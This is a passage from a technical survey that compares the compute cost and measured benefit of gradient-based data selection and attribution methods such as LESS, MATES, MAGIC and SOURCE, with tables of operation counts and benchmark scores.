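| Source of the scores | Scoring (operations) | Training (operations) | Total, relative to training on everything |
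|---|---|---|---|
| None, train on everything | 0 | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 100% |
| Gradients from the same model | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 105% |
| Forward pass of the same model | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 38% |
| Gradients from a model 1/100 the size | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 6% |
| None, random 5% | 0 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 5% |

Scoring data with gradients from the same model and then training on the selected subset takes more compute than one epoch on the full dataset, however good the subset is. Selection compares better over more epochs, because full training takes more compute while scoring takes the same amount. Over four epochs, scoring with one checkpoint's gradients and training on 5% of the data takes as much compute as 1.2 epochs on the full dataset. With four checkpoints, the total rises to 4.2 epochs, which is more than the four epochs of full training.

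With a scoring model one hundredth the size of the full model, selecting a subset and training on it takes 6% of the compute of full training. The subset must therefore also beat a random 6% of the data, which takes the same compute to train on. If the full-sized model does a forward pass over all the data, the fair comparison is a random 38%.

In pretraining, the pool of candidate data is often larger than the developer has the compute to train on. If the developer keeps one token in ten, scoring the whole pool with gradients from a model the same size as the one being trained takes ten times as much compute as the training itself. Scoring with a model one hundredth the size adds only 10% to the training compute.

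### GraNd and EL2N

The simplest gradient score has no query. GraNd is the length of an example's gradient early in training, averaged over several runs with different random starting parameters:

$$\mathrm{GraNd}_t(z) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_t}\,\lVert \nabla L(z,\theta_t)\rVert.$$

An example with a short gradient barely moves the parameters, so it seems safe to drop. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) proposed a gradient-length score for image classifiers, called GraNd, and a substitute, EL2N, that needs no gradient. EL2N is the average length of the error vector p − y, where p holds the predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the correct answer and 0 elsewhere. If a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first is correct, the error is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and its length is 0.37. If the probabilities are instead 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the length is 1.21.

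GraNd and EL2N are related because an example's gradient is a sum of the gradients of the model's outputs, each multiplied by the matching entry of the error vector. If the output gradients were perpendicular and equally long for every example, the two scores would rank the examples in the same order.

In a set of small photographs, the images with the lowest scores were typical views of their class, while those with the highest were blurry or taken from odd angles. The TracIn experiments showed that mislabelled examples have large gradients, so high scores can also indicate errors. Keeping only the highest-scoring examples may therefore keep the worst data.

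GraNd and EL2N each store one number per example. In every run, GraNd requires a forward and backward pass and EL2N only a forward pass, but both require partly training the scoring models first.

### Perplexity against costlier scores

In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) pruned pretraining data by EL2N, by perplexity under a separate reference model, and by a memorisation score. To measure memorisation, they gave a model the first 32 tokens of a text it had trained on and counted how many of the next 32 it reproduced exactly. They scored 7.6 billion tokens of web text, kept the lowest, middle or highest 10, 30, 50 or 70%, and trained a new 124-million-parameter model on each subset.

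The best subsets came from the middle of a perplexity ranking made with a 52-billion-parameter reference model. Keeping the middle 50% lowered perplexity on held-out web text by 0.97% compared with training on everything, and keeping the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. EL2N and memorisation did about as well as random pruning, and neither beat training on everything. Keeping the text with the lowest perplexity, which is the easiest to predict, gave the worst results.

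For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training on data pruned by perplexity gave results up to 1.5% better than training on the full dataset. Random pruning sometimes beat the full dataset too, but by less, so part of the gain may not come from the perplexity scores.

These gains did not save any compute. All the 124-million-parameter models trained for 8,000 steps, or 33 billion tokens, so those given smaller datasets repeated them more often. At two operations per parameter per token, the reference model's pass over the data took about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, around 30 times as many as training one of the small models. Scoring could only save compute overall if developers reused the scores for many models or much larger ones.

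EL2N also took a lot of compute. In one version, Marion and colleagues averaged the score over ten reference models, each trained for 1,000 steps. Training these models and running them over the data takes about twice as many operations as training one 124-million-parameter model for the full 8,000 steps.

### Matching the gradient of the full dataset

GraNd and EL2N score each example separately, so they can keep many near-copies. Gradient matching instead looks for a small weighted subset S whose total gradient is close to that of the full dataset:

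$$\min_{S,\gamma}\ \Big\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla L(z_i,\theta) - \sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j \nabla L(z_j,\theta)\Big\rVert.$$

CRAIG, from *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models* (2019), uses a greedy algorithm to choose representative examples and weights each by the number of training examples whose gradients are closest to its own. Suppose four examples have gradients (3, 0), (3, 0.4), (0, 2) and (0.2, 2), which add up to (6.2, 4.4). If CRAIG keeps the first and third with a weight of 2 each, their total is (6, 4), so a step on these two examples has nearly the same effect as a step on all four. GRAD-MATCH has the same aim, but at each step it adds the example that most reduces the remaining error.

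The match holds only for the parameters at which the program computed the gradients. As training continues, gradients that were once similar can diverge, so the program has to compute them all again and choose a new subset. GRAD-MATCH does this every R epochs. According to *KAKURENBO* (2023), GRAD-MATCH uses only last-layer gradients to reduce the computation, but is still impractical for training on many machines because they would have to exchange the gradients.

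With full gradients, training for E epochs on a fraction f of the data, reselected every R epochs, takes about as much compute as fE + E/R ordinary epochs. For an image classifier trained for 200 epochs, with 10% of the data kept and a new subset every 20 epochs, that is 20 + 10 = 30 epochs instead of 200. This saving is possible because such classifiers are trained on every image many times. The CRAIG paper reports neural networks training up to three times as fast. A language model trained on its pretraining data only once gains nothing, because a single selection takes as much compute as the whole run. Last-layer gradients reduce the compute for each selection to about a third of an epoch, but repeated selections would soon use up the saving.

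Moser and colleagues add that a good gradient match reproduces the training update but helps only indirectly on new examples. *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop* (2023) compared matching within single batches with loss-based and random selection on four image datasets and one text dataset, and reported a negative result.

### LESS

LESS (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses a few examples of a particular task to choose fine-tuning data for it. LESS adapts TracIn, which sums gradient dot products over checkpoints.

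1. It fine-tunes the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the data for four epochs and saves a checkpoint after each. This warm-up also supplies the running averages that the Adam optimiser needs.
2. At each checkpoint, it computes the LoRA gradient of every example in the pool, converts it into the step Adam would take, and shortens the result to 8,192 numbers by random projection. These vectors form a reusable gradient store.
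3. It computes and shortens the gradients of the target examples in the same way, but without the Adam conversion, and averages them for each subtask, such as one language in a multilingual test.
4. It scores each example z in the pool against each subtask V_j:

$$\mathrm{score}(z,V_j)=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\eta_i\cos\big(\nabla L(V_j,\theta_i),\ \Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big),$$

where Γ is the Adam step and η the average learning rate in that epoch. An example's final score is its highest over all subtasks, and LESS keeps the top 5%.

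LESS uses cosine similarity to avoid favoring short responses. An example's loss is an average over its tokens, and short responses tend to have larger gradients. With plain dot products, LESS selected too many short examples, and the trained models were markedly worse.

Xia and colleagues used LESS to select 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples. The table compares scores after training on that 5%, a random 5% and all the data. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, TyDiQA tests question answering in nine languages, and BBH tests reasoning.

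| Model | MMLU (all / random / LESS) | TyDiQA (all / random / LESS) | BBH (all / random / LESS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.6 / 46.5 / 50.2 | 54.0 / 52.7 / 56.2 | 43.2 / 38.9 / 41.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 54.5 / 53.4 / 54.0 | 54.3 / 53.0 / 54.6 | 50.8 / 47.0 / 50.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 / 60.0 / 61.8 | 57.7 / 56.9 / 60.3 | 53.0 / 54.5 / 56.0 |

LESS beat the random subset in all nine cases and the full dataset in five. Xia and colleagues suggest that the full dataset contains examples that are irrelevant or harmful to a given task.

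Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 GPU, and storing them takes 17.7 gigabytes. Yin and Rush put the warm-up at another six hours. Reducing this computation lowered the average score on Llama-2-7B from 49.3 with four checkpoints to 47.8 with one. With gradients from the original model and no warm-up, the score was 46.2, hardly better than the 46.0 of random selection.

### Comparisons at equal compute

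Yin and Rush tested whether such gains justify the extra compute. They fine-tuned more than 600 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on the same four instruction collections as Xia and colleagues. The table lists their estimates of the compute needed for scoring, along with the equivalent number of training epochs on the whole pool of 95.7 million tokens. The perplexity and LESS scores come from a 7-billion-parameter model.

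| Method | Scoring (operations) | In epochs of a 7B model | In epochs of a 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 word matching | 10⁸ | about 0 | about 0 |
| Small embedding model | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Perplexity | 1.53 × 10¹⁸ | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| LESS | 8.27 × 10¹⁸ | 1.84 | 0.17 |

When Yin and Rush counted only training compute, LESS was consistently the best method. When they included scoring, BM25 and embeddings gave better results for the same total compute on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Perplexity and LESS did better only on the 70-billion-parameter model, where scoring was a small part of the total. Extrapolating from these results, they estimate that the trained model must be about five times as large as the scoring model for perplexity to be worth the compute, and about ten times as large for gradients. These thresholds are rough because 70 billion was the only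 size they tested above 13 billion.

Reusing the stored training gradients also helps, because LESS then needs new gradients only for the target examples. With a seven-billion-parameter model tested on MMLU, LESS matched the best methods that need less compute when its scoring compute was spread over 10 target tasks, and beat them at 20. All of this assumes one epoch of fine-tuning, and with more epochs, scoring would be a smaller share of the total compute.

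Computing gradients takes more compute as the pool grows. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected from 5.8 million examples and left LESS out of that test because it would have required computing gradients for the whole pool three times. At four operations per parameter per token under LoRA, those three passes would take as much compute as the two epochs for which they trained their models.

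For each of seven tasks, 10,000 examples were selected from a smaller pool of 200,000. Random selection balanced across sources averaged 42.2 points, LESS 44.2 and RDS+ 46.4. RDS+ needs only a forward pass because it compares averages of the model's hidden states. With the full pool, its average rose to 50.5, while several other methods got worse.

In this setting, RDS+ saves more training compute than its scoring uses. Ivison and colleagues used it to pick 326,000 examples, about 6% of the pool, for all seven tasks at once. A model trained on these scored within 0.1 points of one trained on the full pool. Scoring takes a sixth as much compute as two epochs on the full pool, so selection and training together take about 22% of the compute of full training if the chosen examples are of average length. At equal total compute, RDS+ did better than balanced random selection only when about 326,000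 or more examples were selected.

Xia and colleagues had found that an earlier version of this method, which used only the hidden state of the last token, did worse than random selection on all three of their tasks. How a method summarises a text can therefore matter as much as whether it uses gradients.

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, tested each representation with the same selection rule to separate the effects of the two. They sorted a pool into ten groups by similarity to the target examples and trained a model on 500 examples from each group. Higher similarity reliably predicted a lower loss on the target examples only when it was measured with LESS gradients. But a lower loss did not always mean better answers. In the most similar group, embeddings gave better results than LESS on four of five tasks.

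With subsets of 500 to 10,000 examples, LESS performed best on three of the five tasks for Llama-2-7B. Its advantage shrank as the subsets grew, and random subsets often matched or beat the selection methods. On a newer data pool, selection using hidden states and embeddings did as well as LESS or better. Nayak and colleagues compared subsets of equal size, so counting the scoring compute would make LESS look worse.

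### Cheaper gradients and smaller scoring models

One way to reduce the computation is to use only output-layer gradients, which need no backward pass. The attribution method RISE does this, and in *LESSER*, Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026) substitute these gradients for the full gradients in LESS. They calculate that computing gradients accounts for 97 to 99.7% of the operations in LESS and the fine-tuning that follows. LESSER reduces the gradient computation 9.7-fold, mostly because it uses the original model instead of four warm-up checkpoints. If gradients took 97% of the operations, the total falls by about 87%, but computing them still takes more than three times as many operations as the fine-tuning.

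Across four models and five tasks, the scores of models trained on LESSER's and LESS's selections differed by 1.3 points on average, in either direction. Scores with LESSER and random selection differed by 2.6 points on average. LESSER and LESS often rank examples differently, but Zhang and colleagues found that the subsets they choose have similar total gradients, which may be why the trained models perform alike.

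LESSER has also been tested in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers. On arithmetic puzzles, it reached random selection's final accuracy in 15 training steps, 70% fewer than random selection took. But the step count leaves out the compute used to generate and score answers to the candidate problems.

A smaller proxy model can also do the scoring. When Xia and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to select data for Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, training on the selected data beat training on the full dataset in five of six cases. Data selected with Pythia-14M was also useful for training larger models in its family, although Pythia-14M could not solve the tasks itself. Scoring with Pythia-14M is the low-compute case in the budget test when the target model has at least 1.4 billion parameters, 100 times as many as the proxy.

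Existing small models come in only a few sizes, and their gradients may differ from those of the target model. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, therefore build the proxy, called IProX, from the target model itself. They replace each weight matrix W with a low-rank product Ŵ that minimises

$$\big\lVert S^{1/2}(W-\hat W)A^{1/2}\big\rVert,$$

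where A and S are the layer's two K-FAC matrices. Errors count most where inputs are large and the loss is sensitive, so the compression keeps the weights that matter most for influence scores. They then train the proxy briefly to match the target model's gradients and predictions.

The table shows average scores on MMLU, BBH and TyDiQA after fine-tuning each target model on the 5% of the data selected using each scoring model.

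| Target model | Scored by the target | Scored by an existing small model | Scored by the smallest IProX proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.05 | 47.35 (1B) | 47.54 (1.3B) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.16 | 44.12 (1B) | 45.65 (1.6B) |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.69 | 63.81 (1.7B) | 64.18 (1.5B) |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.22 | 59.06 (1.5B) | 60.43 (3.3B) |

The proxy did better each time, but it was smaller than the existing small model only for Qwen3. For the Llama model, scoring took about 90 minutes with the target, 40 with the existing small model and 43 to 51 with IProX, including the time to build the proxy. The comparisons don't include a randomly chosen subset, so they show which scoring model is best but not whether the benefit of selection justifies the compute. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that cutting the matrices to less than a tenth of their rank badly damages a model, so compression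 is unlikely to produce a useful proxy one hundredth the size.

### Predicting influence, or selecting during training

MATES, by Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), trains a small model to predict each text's influence, which avoids computing gradients for most of the corpus. The researchers take a sample of texts, train the language model for one step on each, and measure how much its loss on a reference task falls. They then fine-tune BERT-base, a text model with about 110 million parameters, to predict this number from the text, and score the corpus with the fine-tuned model. The language model continues training on a fifth of the texts, sampled to favor higher scores. They repeat the procedure every 10,000 steps because the most useful data change as the model learns.

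A 410-million-parameter model was pretrained on 25 billion tokens with each of several methods. The operation counts in the table include those used for selection, and accuracy is averaged over nine tasks.

| Method | Total operations | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.35 × 10¹⁹ | 44.5% |
| SemDeDup (removes near-duplicates) | 7.81 × 10¹⁹ | 45.2% |
| MATES | 8.11 × 10¹⁹ | 45.8% |
| QuRating (quality ratings learned from a larger model) | 26.35 × 10¹⁹ | 45.2% |
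| LESS | 246.35 × 10¹⁹ | 44.6% |

Compared with random selection, LESS used 39 times as much compute and gained almost nothing, while MATES used 28% more and gained 1.3 points. The MATES gap would have been narrower if random selection had been given the extra 28% as additional training. But Yu, Das and Xiong also compared accuracy at equal compute and found that MATES reached some accuracy levels with less than half the operations random selection needed. With a one-billion-parameter model, the overhead of MATES fell to 13%, because its predictor does not grow with the main model.

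Online selection uses gradients that training computes anyway. At each step, GREATS estimates how much each example in the batch would reduce the loss on a validation set, then updates the model with only the best examples. It gets the gradient dot products for this estimate from the ordinary backward pass, as In-Run Data Shapley does. Each step takes slightly more compute than ordinary training on the whole batch, so GREATS can save compute only if training needs fewer steps.

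*Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) compares online methods on Llama-3.1-8B, first with clean data and then with 20% of the responses corrupted.

| Method | Average score, clean data | Average score, 20% corrupted | Corrupted share of selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | 54.20 | 51.10 | 20.0% |
| Random part of the batch | 52.55 | 49.60 | 20.0% |
| CRAIG | 53.40 | 49.80 | 29.8% |
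| GRAD-MATCH | 53.68 | 50.20 | 27.5% |
| GREATS | 54.58 | 52.70 | 9.8% |
| Loom (the paper's own method) | 56.53 | 55.40 | 3.6% |

CRAIG and GRAD-MATCH picked more corrupted examples than random selection would have, presumably because they are designed to reproduce the gradient of the whole batch, including its errors. GREATS avoided most of the corrupted examples but saved little time. It reached the final score of ordinary training in 88% of the steps, but selection slowed each step, so it took 96% as long. Its advantage was only 0.4 points on clean data and larger on data that contained errors.

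*OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) applies online selection to pretraining. It scores the updates that the optimiser would make, instead of the raw gradients, and compresses them with CountSketch. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers report 4.7% extra compute and an average gain of 2.2 points over random selection on ten benchmarks. Training on 30 billion selected tokens beat training on 200 billion unselected ones. However, OPUS steers selection towards texts from the corpus that resemble benchmark questions, so part of its advantage over random selection may come from targeting the benchmarks.

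### What open pretraining corpora use

Developers of open pretraining corpora rely on simpler filters. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues describe the usual approach as filtering documents once, before training. FineWeb, a large corpus of web text, uses deduplication and quality rules, and its subset FineWeb-Edu adds a classifier for educational content. DCLM and Ultra-FineWeb also use quality classifiers. None of these filters requires gradients from the model that will train on the data.

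Scoring a token with a 100-million-parameter classifier takes 1/240 as many operations as training an eight-billion-parameter model on it. If the classifier keeps one token in ten, scoring adds about 4% to the training compute. The scores also don't depend on the model being trained, so the corpus needs to be scored only once for everyone who downloads it. Gradient-based selection could still help after such filtering, since OPUS improved results on data that classifiers had already filtered.

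## What does it cost to differentiate through an entire training run?

Differentiating through a whole training run takes about three to five times as much compute as the run itself, and each query needs its own calculation. The result is the exact rate at which the query's loss changes with the weight of each training example. This method, called unrolled differentiation, follows every step of training, so unlike influence functions it doesn't need training to reach a minimum, and unlike TracIn it accounts for later steps. For a long time it worked only on tiny models. In 2024, the largest model anyone had applied it to exactly had 300,000 parameters, according to Bae and colleagues.

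### Training as one long function

Suppose every training example i has a weight w_i that multiplies its loss. Ordinary training sets all the weights to 1, and setting a weight to 0 removes the example. If the starting parameters, data order and learning rates stay fixed, the finished model depends only on the weights, and so does the query's loss, f(w). The derivative of f with respect to w_i measures the influence of example i. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) calls such a derivative through the training process a metagradient.

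Let s_t be the state after t steps, meaning the parameters and any running averages that the optimiser keeps, and let h_t be the update that turns s_t into s_{t+1}. The calculation starts with the query's gradient at the final state and works backwards:

$$\Delta_t = \Delta_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial w} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Delta_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial w}.$$

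Here Δ_t is the derivative of the query's loss with respect to the state s_t. The first formula carries it back one step, and the second collects each step's contribution to the derivatives with respect to the weights.

Two steps of gradient descent on the one-parameter model with loss ½(θ − z)² show how this works. Let θ start at 0 and the learning rate be 0.5. The first step trains on the example 4 and the second on the example 6:

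$$\theta_1 = 0 - 0.5\,w_1(0-4) = 2, \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - 0.5\,w_2(\theta_1-6) = 4.$$

The query is 5, so its loss is 0.5 and its derivative with respect to θ₂ is 4 − 5 = −1. Raising w₂ moves θ₂ at a rate of −0.5 × (2 − 6) = 2, so the derivative for the second example is −1 × 2 = −2. The second step multiplies any earlier change in θ by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the derivative with respect to θ₁ is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. Raising w₁ moves θ₁ at a rate of 2, so the derivative for the first example is −0.5 × 2 = −1.

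Unrolling shows that both examples lower the query's loss, the second twice as strongly as the first. TracIn would reverse their order, scoring them 10 and 6, because it ignores the halving. Retraining gives the same order as unrolling, since the loss rises by 1.5 without the first example and by 4 without the second.

However, the predicted rises were only 1 and 2. The derivative is accurate only for tiny changes in weight, and removing half the training data is a large one. Lowering w₁ by 1% raises the loss by 0.01005, almost exactly the predicted 0.01.

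### Why memory runs out

The backward calculation needs the states in reverse order. Standard software could treat the whole run as one computation, but it would then store the intermediate results of every operation. Engstrom and colleagues say this would take terabytes even for a small classifier of handwritten digits. Saving only the state after each step and rebuilding the intermediate results one step at a time takes much less space.

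Even that is too much for a large model. With Adam, each parameter needs 12 bytes: four for its value and four for each of the two running averages. One saved state of a model with eight billion parameters takes 96 gigabytes, and 10,000 steps take 960 terabytes. *GUILD* (2026), which applies the same technique to robot-control policies, points out that storing even hundreds of intermediate models can take an impractical amount of memory.

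Some methods avoid saving states. Reversible learning reconstructs each earlier state from the later one, but Engstrom and colleagues note that ordinary gradient descent isn't reversible and that rounding errors cause problems in practice. Forward-mode differentiation computes the derivatives as training proceeds, so it never has to revisit earlier states. But its compute grows with the number of data weights, and here each training example has its own weight.

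### Recomputing instead of storing

If training is deterministic, a program can delete a state and later rebuild it by replaying training from an earlier one. REPLAY, an algorithm by Engstrom and colleagues, does this recursively. It divides the run into k segments and saves only the state at the start of each. It then divides the last segment in the same way, and so on, until it has a short sequence of consecutive states that it can differentiate through. Afterwards it deletes those states and moves to the preceding segment. For a run of T steps, REPLAY stores about k log_k(T) states and needs about as many training steps as 1 + log_k(T) full runs.

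Quirke and colleagues added a schedule to Bergson for saving training states. The schedule's compute grows in proportion to the number of steps N, and its storage grows with √N. For a 10,000-step run, the simplest such schedule saves every hundredth state, then replays each stretch of 100 steps once, starting with the last. The table compares the options for the eight-billion-parameter model.

| Schedule for 10,000 steps | States held at once | Space | Training steps, including the original run |
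|---|---|---|---|
| Save every state | 10,000 | 960 TB | 10,000 |
| REPLAY, k = 2 | about 27 | 2.6 TB | about 143,000 |
| REPLAY, k = 10 | about 40 | 3.8 TB | about 50,000 |
| Square-root schedule | up to 200 | 19 TB | about 20,000 |

The square-root schedule needs about seven times as much space as REPLAY with k = 2, but takes only a seventh as many steps. Disk space is much cheaper than GPU time, so the extra space is usually worth it.

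The step counts leave out the differentiation itself. Each update already contains a backward pass, so differentiating through it means running a backward pass over a backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues put this at two to three times the operations of an ordinary backward pass. By the rule that training takes six operations per parameter and token, the original run and one replay take 12, and the double backward pass adds 8 to 12. The total is 3.3 to 4 times the compute of ordinary training. The operations also run more slowly, because their implementation needs 32-bit number formats and cannot use FlashAttention, a standard program for speeding up attention layers.

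### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses REPLAY for attribution. One backward calculation gives the derivative for every training example. To predict the effect of removing a group of examples, MAGIC adds up their derivatives and reverses the sign.

MAGIC requires deterministic training and predicts how one particular model would have turned out if its training data were different but its starting parameters and data order were the same. Most attribution methods instead try to predict how a newly trained model would behave on average. Keeping the starting parameters and data order fixed removes the training noise that obscures leave-one-out effects in ordinary retraining. A developer who wants the average effect can repeat the calculation for several random seeds, which takes several times as much compute.

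MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a slight change in the weights changes the derivatives only slightly. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training routines often give infinite or useless metagradients. Repeated multiplication can cause this. In a direction where the curvature is −1, a step with a learning rate of 0.01 multiplies any earlier change by 1.01. Over 10,000 steps the factor reaches about 10⁴³, which is more than a 32-bit floating-point number can hold.

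Adam causes another problem because it divides by √v, where v is the running average of squared gradients. The derivative of 1/√v is −½v^(−3/2), which is about −5 × 10¹⁷ when v is 10⁻¹². Adding 10⁻⁶ under the root, as Quirke and colleagues did when they fine-tuned GPT-2, reduces this to about −5 × 10⁸. But it makes Adam take smaller steps for parameters with small gradients, so the model analyzed with MAGIC differs slightly from the one ordinary Adam would have produced.

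To find settings that make training smooth, Engstrom and colleagues train a model three times, with no change to the data, a small change and twice that change. Training counts as smooth if most parameters move in the same direction both times. For an image classifier, larger batches, wider layers and a scaled-down output made training smoother and reduced accuracy only slightly. Ilyas and Engstrom offer a simpler fix: train for a few hundred steps first and differentiate only through the rest. The data used in those first steps gets no scores.

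Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data and retrained with everything else unchanged. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned with LoRA. Methods that need less compute scored far lower. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%, because the linear approximation holds only near the original dataset. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, later measured an LDS of 0.91 for the same type of image classifier with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a fine-tuned language model with 92 million parameters, the score was above 0.99 at both removal levels.

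### The price of many queries

Ilyas and Engstrom report that each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much compute as training. For the image classifier, a single query took 15 minutes on one A100 GPU, less time than with TRAK or EK-FAC. But a hundred queries take as much compute as 300 to 500 training runs, whereas the compute needed for TRAK and EK-FAC hardly changes with the number of queries.

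One backward calculation is enough to score training data against the average loss on a hundred queries, because the calculation can start from any differentiable function of the final model. Getting separate scores for each query is harder. Chen and colleagues' method, SPELL, relies on differentiation being linear. If the backward calculation starts from a weighted sum of query gradients, it returns the same weighted sum of the queries' scores. SPELL measures a few well-chosen sums and estimates every query's scores from them. Each measurement also needs a forward-mode pass through training.

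For 500 queries, SPELL reached an LDS of 0.34 on the image classifier and 0.39 on the language model with 50 backward calculations, and 0.45 and 0.55 with 100. With 100, it therefore gets roughly half of MAGIC's accuracy from a fifth of the backward calculations. This is better than computing exact scores for the first 100 queries and using them to estimate the rest (0.34 and 0.41), but SPELL loses much of the accuracy advantage that justified MAGIC's extra computation.

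*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proposes a forward-mode method that prepares in advance for any query and any deletion. Keeping the error below ε requires the storage of about 1/ε² models, up to logarithmic factors, and slows training by a similar factor. Halving the error therefore roughly quadruples both storage and training time. The guarantee depends on an assumption that Gunn calls stability, which has been checked only in a minimal set of experiments with microgpt, a very small language model.

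### SOURCE

SOURCE, by Bae and colleagues, approximates unrolling from a handful of checkpoints. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. A segment of K steps with learning rate η then multiplies an earlier change by (1 − ησ)^K in a direction with curvature σ, which is roughly e^(−ηKσ). An example used within the segment has its gradient in that direction multiplied by

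$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

For example, a segment of 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1 has ηK = 10. In a steep direction with curvature 1, almost nothing of an earlier change survives the segment, and the factor for examples within it is 1, the same as for an influence function. In a flat direction with curvature 0.01, about 90% of an earlier change survives. The factor is 9.5, while the undamped inverse Hessian would give 100, because 100 steps are too few for the parameters to move that far. An influence function with damping of 1/(ηK) = 0.1 would give 9.1. With a single segment, SOURCE is close to an ordinary influence function whose damping is set by the length of training instead of being guessed.

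Bae and colleagues mostly ran SOURCE with six checkpoints in three segments. Each checkpoint needs its own EK-FAC matrices and its own pass over the training data, so SOURCE takes six times as much compute as EK-FAC influence. Averaging the parameters within each segment beforehand reduces this to three times as much. As with EK-FAC influence, many queries can share this computation.

On models of up to 120 million parameters, SOURCE generally predicted the results of retraining better than TracIn, TRAK and EK-FAC. Its advantage was clearest where influence functions have the least justification. In one test, Bae and colleagues trained networks on partly corrupted data and stopped after three epochs, long before convergence. SOURCE did best, and influence functions did worse than TracIn. In another test, they trained a model on one dataset and then on a second, and measured which examples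 from the first still mattered. SOURCE can treat the two stages as separate segments, whereas an influence function has to pool the data as if the model had trained on everything at once. Pretraining followed by fine-tuning has the same two-stage structure, but SOURCE is still a much rougher approximation than MAGIC.

### Using metagradients to choose data

Metagradients can also be used to improve a dataset. Engstrom and colleagues repeatedly trained Gemma-2B on instruction data, computed the metagradient of the loss on a few target examples, and used it to decide which training examples to add or remove copies of. To save compute, they applied the adjustable weights at a single step, 150 steps before the end, so they had to differentiate through only the last part of the run. On BBH, the reasoning test, accuracy was 36.7%, compared with 35.2% both for LESS and for training on all the data.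 On MMLU it was 42.5%, compared with 41.8% for LESS and 41.2% for all the data. These are small gains for a method that retrains the model at every round. The method also showed signs of overfitting, since it adjusted 270,679 counts to suit a handful of target examples.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, reduce the resources needed by differentiating through one segment of training at a time and updating the examples' weights after each. They also learn a rule that computes an example's weight from its content, so that it applies to new data, and they transfer weights from small models to larger ones. In one test, they trained a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people prefer, on 155,577 human judgements. The learned weights cut the loss on separate science, mathematics and coding questions by 15% compared with equal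 weights. They divided training into at most 20 segments. Differentiating through only a step or so at a time worked significantly worse, which suggests that the long-range effects are worth computing.

### Seven billion parameters

The largest model used with full unrolling appears to be the seven-billion-parameter one that Quirke and colleagues tested on biosecurity questions. Its developers had filtered dangerous biology out of its pretraining data. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to score all 130 million fine-tuning tokens, 85% of which came from a collection of biosecurity-related texts.

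Three choices made this practical. Combining all the questions into one query meant the method needed only one backward calculation. Batches of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens kept the run to about 1,000 steps. Training also used LoRA at rank 32, which adds fewer than 100 million parameters to a typical model of this size. A saved state then takes about a gigabyte instead of 84, and saving every state would take about a terabyte. LoRA reduces computation much less than it reduces storage.

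Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on the questions by 0.062, about 20 times the 0.003 rise from removing a random 10%. A rise of 0.062 lowers the probability of a correct answer by about 6%, so the model kept most of its ability. MAGIC's scores evidently remain useful for removals much larger than the tiny changes for which they are exact. But the experiment didn't compare MAGIC with a method that needs less compute, so it doesn't show that unrolling was necessary to find these tokens.

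### Why pretraining remains out of reach

The main obstacle is compute, not storage. Pretraining the eight-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens, at four million tokens per step, takes 2.5 million steps. The square-root schedule would hold about 3,200 states, or 300 terabytes, which a large company could afford. But a single query would take three to five times the compute of pretraining, or around 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and few developers would pay for that.

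The calculation also becomes numerically unstable over such long runs. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) tests MAGIC on language models with 86 and 152 million parameters trained from scratch, and reports that unrolling thousands of pretraining steps causes numerical overflow. Stabilising the calculation gives finite scores, but checking whether they still predict the effect of removing data requires retraining. A developer would also have to choose smooth settings before pretraining begins and ensure that thousands of GPUs can reproduce every step.

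Outsiders usually have only a model's final weights, so they can't differentiate through its training run. Occasional checkpoints would not be enough for MAGIC, because replaying a run requires the optimiser's averages, the exact order of the data and every other random choice. A full training state is also six times as large as the half-precision weights that developers typically publish. SOURCE needs much less, so it could work with a few public checkpoints if the training data and learning rates were public too.

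## Why has dataset distillation stayed with small models and datasets?

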